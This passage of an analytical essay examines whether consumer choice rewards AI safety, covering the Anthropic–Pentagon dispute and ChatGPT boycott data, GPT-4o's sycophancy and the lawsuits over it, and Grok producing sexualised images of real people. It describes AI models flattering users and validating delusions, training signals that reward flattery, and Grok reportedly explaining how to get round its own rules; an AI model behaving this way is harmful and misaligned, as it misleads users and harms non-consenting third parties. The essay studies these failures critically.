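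OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. It said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its contract allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI relied on existing law, technical safeguards and its own engineers to limit those uses. Critics replied that American law permits a lot of surveillance. OpenAI kept the contract, but on 2 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional wording that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. He also admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

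The two companies therefore differed less than it seemed. Both said they opposed the same two uses, and they disagreed mainly about who should have the final say over uses the government considers lawful. Few people deciding whether to delete ChatGPT would have compared the contracts, but they saw that one company had refused and suffered for it while the other had signed.

### Where the dispute stands

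Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one for violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

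The appeals court did not question Anthropic's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she believed the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

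The majority's reading could affect any developer that sells to the Pentagon. A code of conduct is worth more to customers if the developer builds it into the model, where nobody can quietly ignore it, but under this ruling, building it in also makes the developer a risk.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

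For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the September ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. The Pentagon confirmed in the autumn that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 20 November, Michael was still calling the company a supply chain risk.

### Deletions, downloads and reviews

The consumer reaction became widely known through figures from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent from Friday 27 to Saturday 28 February, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous 30 days.

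| Change from the day before, United States | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude reached first place in Apple's American app store on the Saturday and stayed there for at least four days, while ChatGPT slipped to second. On Monday 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Some of the newcomers paid, and Claude's American revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28 per cent on the Friday and by another 25 per cent on the Saturday.

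One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 per cent on Saturday and doubled on Sunday. On Monday they rose by another 480 per cent to more than 5,000, while five-star reviews fell by 42 per cent.

### What a 295 per cent rise means

A rise of 295 per cent means that almost four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday. Lee does not give the number for either day, so the percentage cannot show what share of users left. It would be the same whether deletions rose from one user in 1,000 to about four in 1,000, or from one in 100,000 to about four in 100,000.

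The usual 9 per cent is also easy to misread, because an average of daily changes can be positive when nothing is growing. If uninstalls rise by half one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the average daily change is about 8 per cent. Actual growth of 9 per cent every day would have increased uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. Comparing 295 with 9 therefore shows little more than that Saturday was a very unusual day.

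Lee also gives a more useful figure. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were 200 per cent above the average for the previous 30 days, or three times the normal level. Over those four days, the extra deletions equalled eight days of normal deletions. If one user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, the extra deletions amount to 0.8 per cent of users. Some of them may have kept using ChatGPT through its website.

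The one-star reviews show how much a small base matters, because Lee does give one actual number for them, 5,000 on Monday. If the figures all cover the same reviews, working backwards through the three daily rises gives only about 50 on Friday. The 775 per cent rise would then have been from about 50 reviews to about 430, for an app with a vast number of users.

The number of active users changed less. ChatGPT's daily users in America fell by 13 per cent on Saturday, but Lee also puts them only 2 per cent below the previous week. Much of the fall was probably the normal weekend lull, since people use the app for work and study. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose by 3 per cent on Monday.

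Claude's growth looks enormous partly because Claude was small. Its American daily users increased by about 27 per cent over the three days. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger. If that ratio roughly holds in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a per cent of its users even if every new Claude user had come from it, and OpenAI might barely have noticed.

### Did users choose on values?

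The timing is good evidence that users who left ChatGPT were reacting to OpenAI's deal. On Friday, when the dispute was widely reported, downloads of both ChatGPT and Claude rose. On Saturday, ChatGPT's downloads fell while Claude's rose faster. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the talks, also gained downloads faster than usual. A general rise in interest in AI should have helped all three apps, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT became worse or more expensive overnight.

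It is harder to say how much of Claude's rise has the same explanation. Claude ranked 124th in Apple's store on 28 January and had climbed most of the way to the top by 22 February, five days before Trump's order, though the last 20 places may well take more downloads than the first 100. The New Consumer, using card-payment data from the research firm Consumer Edge, dates the upturn in Americans' spending on Claude even earlier, to around the end of 2025.

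Several things could have caused that earlier rise. Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, mocking adverts in chatbots just as OpenAI was preparing to introduce them. This gave people who disliked adverts a reason to try Claude that was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how carrying adverts affects whether users stay and subscribe. Anthropic also released new models that month, and it had recently added a feature that let users import a rival assistant's memory of them.

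The dispute then gave Claude extensive publicity. Some people presumably downloaded it out of curiosity after the president attacked it, and others because it was at the top of the chart. Similarweb, another company that tracks apps and websites, cautioned at the time that politics might not be the only reason for the surge.

Users may have had several political reasons for leaving. A user who disliked the Trump administration could delete ChatGPT without having any opinion about autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel also attacked Iran on 28 February, the day of the biggest jump in deletions, so some users may have been reacting to the war. These motives also reflect users' values, but a developer cannot rely on them to reward caution. It might lose users by refusing to work with the military if its customers liked the government.

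App data do not record why users deleted ChatGPT. County figures would help a little, because partisan anger should be strongest where Trump is least popular, while concern about AI weapons might be spread more evenly.

### Whether the change lasted

Claude kept growing after the first weekend. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* relays an analysis, published on 28 March, of card payments by about 28 million Americans. The analysis found record numbers of paying Claude subscribers. But OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March, according to The New Consumer.

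ChatGPT also had a large lead among AI users in general. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of them and Gemini for 25 per cent, which leaves at most 17 per cent for Claude and all the others together. Claude did much better in coding, where it had a third of the tasks.

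The most favourable evidence for a lasting shift comes from YipitData, which tracks the emailed receipts of a panel of American consumers. It followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of December 2025. By 30 June, 24.7 per cent of them paid only for Claude and 5 per cent only for ChatGPT. About two thirds still paid for both.

ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude were far more likely to drop ChatGPT than those who did not. But they had all been paying for Claude before the dispute began, and both companies changed their products over those six months. Without the same figures for an earlier half-year, nobody can tell whether the dispute caused the difference. ChatGPT also kept 80.4 per cent of the subscribers who had not been paying for Claude, so there was no general departure of paying customers.

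### What card payments reveal about loyalty

The broadest study of these customers is *Competition in Generative AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026). It uses anonymous card records from the payments company Fiserv, covering 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The main sample includes only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to make it more likely that the card was that person's main one. This leaves 82 million consumers, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. One of the economists is a paid consultant to Fiserv, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

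In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. 2.4 per cent paid OpenAI and 0.5 per cent paid Anthropic, the same ratio of about five to one that Consumer Edge had found in March. Nearly all the paying consumers were on plans costing $30 a month or less.

Egan and colleagues found that customers leave easily. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 per cent were still subscribed after a year, a lower share than for many other subscription products. Switching rose around major model releases, and payments to Anthropic grew quickly after one of them. The paper's main findings do not include an estimate of the dispute's effect, which would have to be separated from the effects of the model releases around it.

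Their statistical model of demand is more relevant to values. It separates a consumer's general taste for AI from any taste for one provider. People differ greatly in the first, while the second is comparatively small, and someone who values OpenAI's product tends to value Anthropic's as well. If a large group of customers had felt strongly about one company's principles, this would have appeared in the model as a taste for that provider. But the data start in 2021 and include only two months after the dispute, so a recent change in attitudes might hardly affect the result.

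When customers have little loyalty, a boycott is easier to start, but the company they switch to profits less from it. A customer who will leave ChatGPT over a military contract may leave Claude a few months later for a better model. At the retention rates in the study, a company that gained 1,000 subscribers in one weekend would still have between 200 and 450 of them a year later.

Other data make customers look more loyal. CBS News reports that an analysis by the bank PNC found AI subscriptions were "getting stickier" and lasted seven months on average. Even so, a seven-month average is consistent with many customers leaving. If subscribers left at a steady rate, only about 16 per cent would remain after a year. The true figure is probably higher, because an average that includes current subscriptions understates how long they will last. YipitData's retention figure may be high because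 a panel of people subscribed on a given day contains many long-standing customers and few who try a service for a month.

Card records also leave out most of the people who could have taken part in the boycott. Estimates of how many Americans pay for AI range from 2 per cent of households (PNC) to 4.5 per cent of consumers (PYMNTS, *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses*, 2026). Everyone else uses a free version, an employer's account or nothing. When a free user deletes ChatGPT, OpenAI loses some advertising revenue and perhaps a future subscriber, but no monthly fee. The records also exclude company contracts, and a subscription bought through an app store may not appear under the developer's name. Above all, the records don't show why someone made a payment.

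Surveys can ask users for their reasons, but the published ones mostly cover everyday usefulness. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* found that people use an assistant mainly for research, quick answers, rewriting, learning and translation. That is consistent with users switching assistants when new models come out, but it doesn't rule out that values matter when two assistants do those jobs equally well.

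### Which of the six conditions held

The condition that buyers can observe safety was met far better than usual. The difference was public and simple enough to fit in a headline, and users did not have to take Anthropic's word for it, because the government was complaining about the same refusal. Refusing also meant giving up a large defence contract, which few companies would do just to look principled. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, a careless seller can copy a careful one's claims for free.

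Users observed a decision about two military uses. They could not learn from it how often Claude gives dangerous medical advice or how well Anthropic tests for biological risks. Anthropic loosened its safety framework that same month, but this did not stop Claude's rise.

Buyers could also switch easily, since both apps had free versions, did much the same work, and charged about $20 a month for a basic subscription. In the earlier price example, a buyer who wanted to protect strangers had to give up as much as $14 a month. A ChatGPT user could move to Claude for nothing, so even a faint preference was enough, which makes the episode a weak test of how much people care. The weekend shows that many people will act on their principles when it is nearly free, but not what they would do if the more principled assistant were slower or cost twice as much.

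Most of the harm would have fallen on other people. American users could be among the targets of mass surveillance, but deleting the app would not make an individual user any safer from it. Those who left on principle were acting more like voters than like shoppers protecting themselves.

The users who deleted ChatGPT had some success in holding OpenAI to account. OpenAI changed the wording of its agreement with the Pentagon within days, but other critics were also pressing it, and nobody can tell how much the deletions contributed. Users cannot check whether the military keeps to the new wording, because its work is secret.

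The condition that a less cautious rival cannot undercut a more cautious one did not hold at all. OpenAI took on the kind of work that Anthropic had refused, and by 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. By then, users who had left ChatGPT for Google's Gemini in protest were customers of another military supplier.

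### The government as a customer

The Pentagon was also choosing based on values, and it wanted fewer restrictions. An ordinary customer who dislikes a company's rules can only switch to another supplier, but the Pentagon could also stop its contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Harris and Cho note that the dispute made contractors cautious.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is the company's own estimate, made during a lawsuit. Replacing $1 billion would take about 4.2 million new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. That is about three times the number of American adults paying for Claude in April, if 0.5 per cent of the roughly 270 million were paying.

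OpenAI also depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but about 20 per cent of Anthropic's. A lasting boycott would therefore hurt OpenAI badly, whereas consumers who approve of Anthropic can replace only a limited part of the revenue it loses when businesses and governments stay away.

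The government had much more trouble leaving Claude than the public had leaving ChatGPT. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, relaying a BBC report, says that the Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline to stop using Claude. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run platform that analysts use to sort satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff kept using Claude throughout the dispute, including in operations against Iran. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed how hard such tools are to remove once an organisation has built them into its systems.

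The Pentagon eventually left Anthropic, and OpenAI's tools have spread within parts of the military. Anthropic could afford the loss. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, the most any company had raised in a stock market debut. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse the Pentagon, no matter how many people downloaded its app that weekend.

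## GPT-4o: users who preferred a less safe model

The people who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal wanted a more cautious company. Six months earlier, in August 2025, other ChatGPT users had pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which the company itself had criticised for flattering people. These users had tried both GPT-4o and its replacement, could switch to a rival for little or nothing, and bore most of the risk themselves. Buyers in that position should be able to reward safety if they want it.

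The risk came from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. A sycophantic model may accept false statements, but it can also flatter users by contradicting them. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, it may reply that they did what was right for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. It is hard to detect because personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against.

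### The April 2025 update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which made the model supportive but insincere. A fuller account published a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the updated model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

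OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour had generally looked good. A small number of ordinary users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and they were mostly worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI's Model Spec discourages it, but nobody had asked these testers to look for it and the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mainly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching harm to a user who enjoyed the answer.

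OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few experts' unease. It released the update because the test users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". A researcher writing in the newsletter Interconnects was fairly sympathetic, because strange models are common in development and overruling the measurements on a hunch feels risky. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem in public use. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent about a day restoring the earlier version.

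### How user approval shapes a model

After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

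Suppose a man tells the model that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9 (these numbers are invented). If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering answer wins once approval counts for more than a third, and at two fifths it wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training repeats this comparison across many conversations, so a modest change in the weight given to approval can change how the model behaves overall, even if nobody decided that it should flatter people.

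The A/B test was unlikely to catch the mistake because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the training had just increased. OpenAI's expert testers were useful because they judged the model on something other than whether it pleased them.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, produced the same effect on a small scale. They trained a small open-weight Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people had given to AI answers in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each individual. Two years later, 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, talked to both of these versions, as well as the unaltered model and a version that was only given a description of the user, without knowing which was which.

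The two versions trained on ratings scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, as judged by another AI model. They also behaved more like companions and less like tools. Participants preferred them, and the odds of ranking one of them first were 1.6 to 1.7 times those for the unaltered model. Some of the preference came not from flattery but from the two versions' answers being longer and more specific. Training on ordinary ratings made the model more sycophantic even though no company was trying to increase engagement.

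### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models, four closed and seven open-weight, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, but a customer who left it for another well-known model might have met the same problem.

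The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
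|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

In the real conflicts, participants' willingness to apologise, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behaviour fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale after a single chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

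Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral adviser. The alternative to flattery was disapproval, so some participants may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed praise. Cheng and colleagues say that neutral answers were hard to include because people often read them as approval. The experiments also recorded only what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised.

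Still, the descriptions of the model as objective are a serious problem for anyone relying on consumer choice. Buyers in Akerlof's market know they can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they lower their offers. Many of these participants thought they could judge quality, yet they rated the worse adviser higher. Users who preferred GPT-4o could see that it was warm but may not have noticed how often it was wrong to agree with them.

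### What the preference is worth

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay for each model, up to $10 a week. Participants bid 33 cents more for the version trained on pooled ratings than for the unaltered model, and 43 cents more for the version that also adapted to them personally. Nobody had to pay, and the bids reflected all the changes to the models.

Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.25 points higher out of 100, so the half-point increase in sycophancy would account for roughly 1.1 points of the two trained versions' gains of 4.3 and 5.8 points over the original. If bids rose in line with ratings, and if the sycophancy itself caused the higher ratings, flattery was worth about 8 cents a week. That is very little, but a developer doesn't have to spend anything extra to make a model agree with people. A safer product usually needs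 much stronger demand to cover the cost of careful testing.

If the trouble is that users don't recognise flattery, a warning might help. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) introduces a browser extension that sends each chatbot answer to another AI model, by default one from a different company. The extension flags possible problems, including flattery and overconfidence, below the answer and explains them if the user clicks.

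Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried it for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found that this awareness did not necessarily visibly change their behaviour. One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them. Forty-five people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and two weeks may be too short for habits to change. But a developer would gain little commercially from such warnings, because people who notice the flattery and keep using the product are still customers.

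### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model's eagerness to please, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company changed its mind within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for subscribers.

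In Hirschman's terms, these users' complaints were voice, and they worked faster than most complaints do. The users wanted the opposite of what a safety campaigner would have asked for, but OpenAI had the same commercial reason to listen to them as it would have had if they had wanted a safer model.

Users also had reasons besides flattery for preferring GPT-4o. In its notice of the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, particularly generating creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Even after most people had stopped using GPT-4o, these subscribers' feedback shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounds.

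GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, and developers could still use it through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI gave better replacements and low use as its reasons for the retirement and did not mention safety. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of those who remained protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

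OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1 per cent of them would be half a million people. At the time of the 0.1 per cent figure, only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it themselves. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice, though the great majority had still moved to other models.

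This is more encouraging than the experiments. Most people apparently accept whichever model the company gives them, so a developer can move nearly all its users to a safer model without losing them, as long as the new one meets their needs. It may still have to resist objections from a small group of customers devoted to the old model. OpenAI could move its users off GPT-4o because the model was closed. If it had published the weights, those customers could have kept using the model indefinitely.

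### The lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy fostered their son's dependence on it, and that it drew him away from his family and encouraged him to end his life. They also say that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies the claims and attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

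In early 2026 the California courts consolidated 12 ChatGPT product liability cases in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases described in the plaintiffs' request for consolidation concerned deaths. By June the group had grown to at least 18 cases, and Florida had become the first American state to sue OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement.

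The coordinated cases were still at an early stage that summer. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers on 4 August. Families and former users have continued to sue. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits in October, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old boy.

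Much may depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that product liability law traditionally covers products, not services. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in October in separate Florida cases about a mass shooting.

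Some of the alleged victims never chose the model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit on behalf of his estate continue alongside a state case on behalf of hers. Another woman alleges that GPT-4o fed her former partner's delusions while he stalked her, and that OpenAI left his account open after she warned the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of her complaint.

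These complaints are allegations, and even if every conversation took place as described, they could not show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than another model. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and some would have been in crisis whatever it told them. GPT-4o was also available for most of the period the complaints cover, so it would appear in many of them even if it were no worse than its rivals. The experiments are better evidence that sycophancy does harm, but they involve much milder effects.

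### Should users get the assistant they prefer?

In its first response to the April episode, OpenAI said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million users across every culture, and promised more ways to customise the assistant. This is sensible for tone, since someone drafting a novel may want enthusiasm that someone checking a contract probably doesn't.

But Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people mattered less than one might expect. Adapting the model to each person's ratings improved its score by only about 1.5 points out of 100 over training on everyone's ratings together. A better method might pick up more individual variation, and the participants were disproportionately Western and English-speaking. Still, this evidence suggests that a liking for agreeable answers is fairly common, and letting users customise the assistant could easily give many of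 them more agreeable answers.

A stronger reply is that adults are entitled to choose a warm assistant even if it is bad for them. OpenAI appealed to "the principle of treating adults like adults" when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. People keep friends who flatter them and ignore their doctors' advice, and few would want a software company to stop them. Some users also valued GPT-4o for reasons a safety researcher might not think to measure.

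This argument works best when adults know what they are choosing. Asking for encouragement is a reasonable decision, but a user who asks for an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one hasn't really chosen flattery. The argument also doesn't cover the teenagers in the lawsuits, or people like Soelberg's mother. It is doubtful for an adult who is losing touch with reality, because the model may be affecting the judgement that the choice depends on. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in most markets to identify users under 18, which should help with teenagers if it is reliable.

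Adults might be able to have the warmth without the flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone separately from the advice. Participants' judgements about the dispute depended on whether the answer endorsed their behaviour, and a friendly tone made no significant difference. A developer could in principle offer an assistant that is kind and still tells people when they are wrong.

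Training one may be harder, because the warmer models in the study that Bengio and colleagues describe also endorsed more false beliefs. Cheng and colleagues avoided this difficulty by fixing the content of each answer. A warmth control is therefore a good answer to GPT-4o's admirers only if the developer checks that turning up the warmth doesn't make the model more agreeable.

The most hopeful reply is that bad publicity forced OpenAI to correct its mistake. When OpenAI published its first account, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. The company withdrew the update, although its test users had liked it, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when the A/B results were good. If it keeps that promise, users' approval will no longer be enough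 to get a sycophantic model released.

Publicity worked in April because the flattery was blatant and reached everyone at once. People could share ridiculous examples, and OpenAI was embarrassed within days. Milder flattery gives journalists much less to report, and its effects appear in private quarrels that nobody connects with a chatbot. OpenAI's correction also restored the earlier GPT-4o, whose behaviour is at issue in several of the lawsuits. Adam Raine died before the April update, so all his conversations were with earlier versions. In August, paying customers asked OpenAI to bring back broadly the same model.

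## Grok's sexualised images: harm to people who are not customers

The people who wanted GPT-4o back were mostly putting themselves at risk. A few months later, customers of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to harm third parties. From the last days of 2025, they asked it for sexualised pictures of real people who had not consented, and it produced them in enormous numbers.

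### What Grok allowed

Grok has its own app and website, but it also works inside X, the social network that Musk owns. On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to an Independent article republished by Newswav. Users needed no skill, only a request such as "put her in a bikini", which the Journal gives as typical. Grok then posted the result on X, where the woman's friends and colleagues could see it.

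The starting material was ordinary photographs that people had put online. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists celebrities, politicians and reportedly children among the victims.

In later lawsuits, two American states accuse xAI of advertising a "spicy mode", with which users could make nude pictures or videos of real people from their photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, an estimated 83.5 million people were using Grok each month.

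### Counting the images

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, put the total over 11 days at about three million sexualised images of men, women and children.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains how CCDH reached the larger figure. CCDH sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made and used AI to help classify the sample. It counted 12,995 images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised and scaled this up to the total. The same method gave an estimate of about 23,000 images that appeared to show children.

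If the sample was random, the main figure has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain. It implies a count of about 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

A bigger doubt is how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some images may have shown invented people or the users themselves, and one woman may have appeared in many. However, both estimates cover only what Grok posted on X, so they leave out images people made privately in the app. Even if only one in ten of CCDH's estimated three million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000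 images in 11 days.

There is little to compare these numbers with. Bengio and colleagues list non-consensual intimate imagery among the malicious uses of general-purpose AI. They say that such harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

### The company's restrictions

On about 9 January, xAI limited the feature to paying users. This presumably reduced the number of images, and a payment record may have deterred some people who would otherwise have used the feature. But it is a strange remedy for harm to third parties. Economists often recommend taxing a product that hurts outsiders, because a tax raises the price for buyers without letting the seller keep the extra money. A subscription also raises the price, but the seller keeps the money, so it has a reason to keep supplying the customers who remain.

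Jay Jones, the attorney general of Virginia, makes much the same complaint in his state's lawsuit. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* reports that he alleges people who paid could still produce the material and that Musk's companies profited from it.

On 14 January xAI added technical limits on edits that undress people, and said it had blocked pictures of people in revealing clothing wherever these were illegal. Virginia alleges that users could still make such pictures through Grok's separate app and website, and that Grok's responses sometimes explained how to get round its rules. In February Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when the user stated that the person had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated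 images of well-known women were still on the service.

By October xAI had restricted British users of the separate Grok service from viewing, creating or sharing pornography, according to UA.News' *Ofcom probes X over online safety laws*. Like the January rule, this restriction depends on the country, so it does little for a woman whose country forbids such pictures if a stranger elsewhere can still make one of her.

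### Why victims and careful rivals could not stop it

In Hirschman's account, unhappy customers can leave or complain, but people who had never used Grok could not stop using it. Some victims surely had accounts on X and could have closed them, but anyone with a copy of their photograph could still have uploaded it, and victims without an account would have found it harder to discover and report the images. Victims could still complain, but a company loses no revenue by ignoring a complaint from someone who pays it nothing, unless a journalist or a regulator takes it up.

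The people harmed by these images could not protect themselves by buying from another company. A woman who subscribed to the assistant with the strictest safeguards on the market would have been just as exposed to Grok's users.

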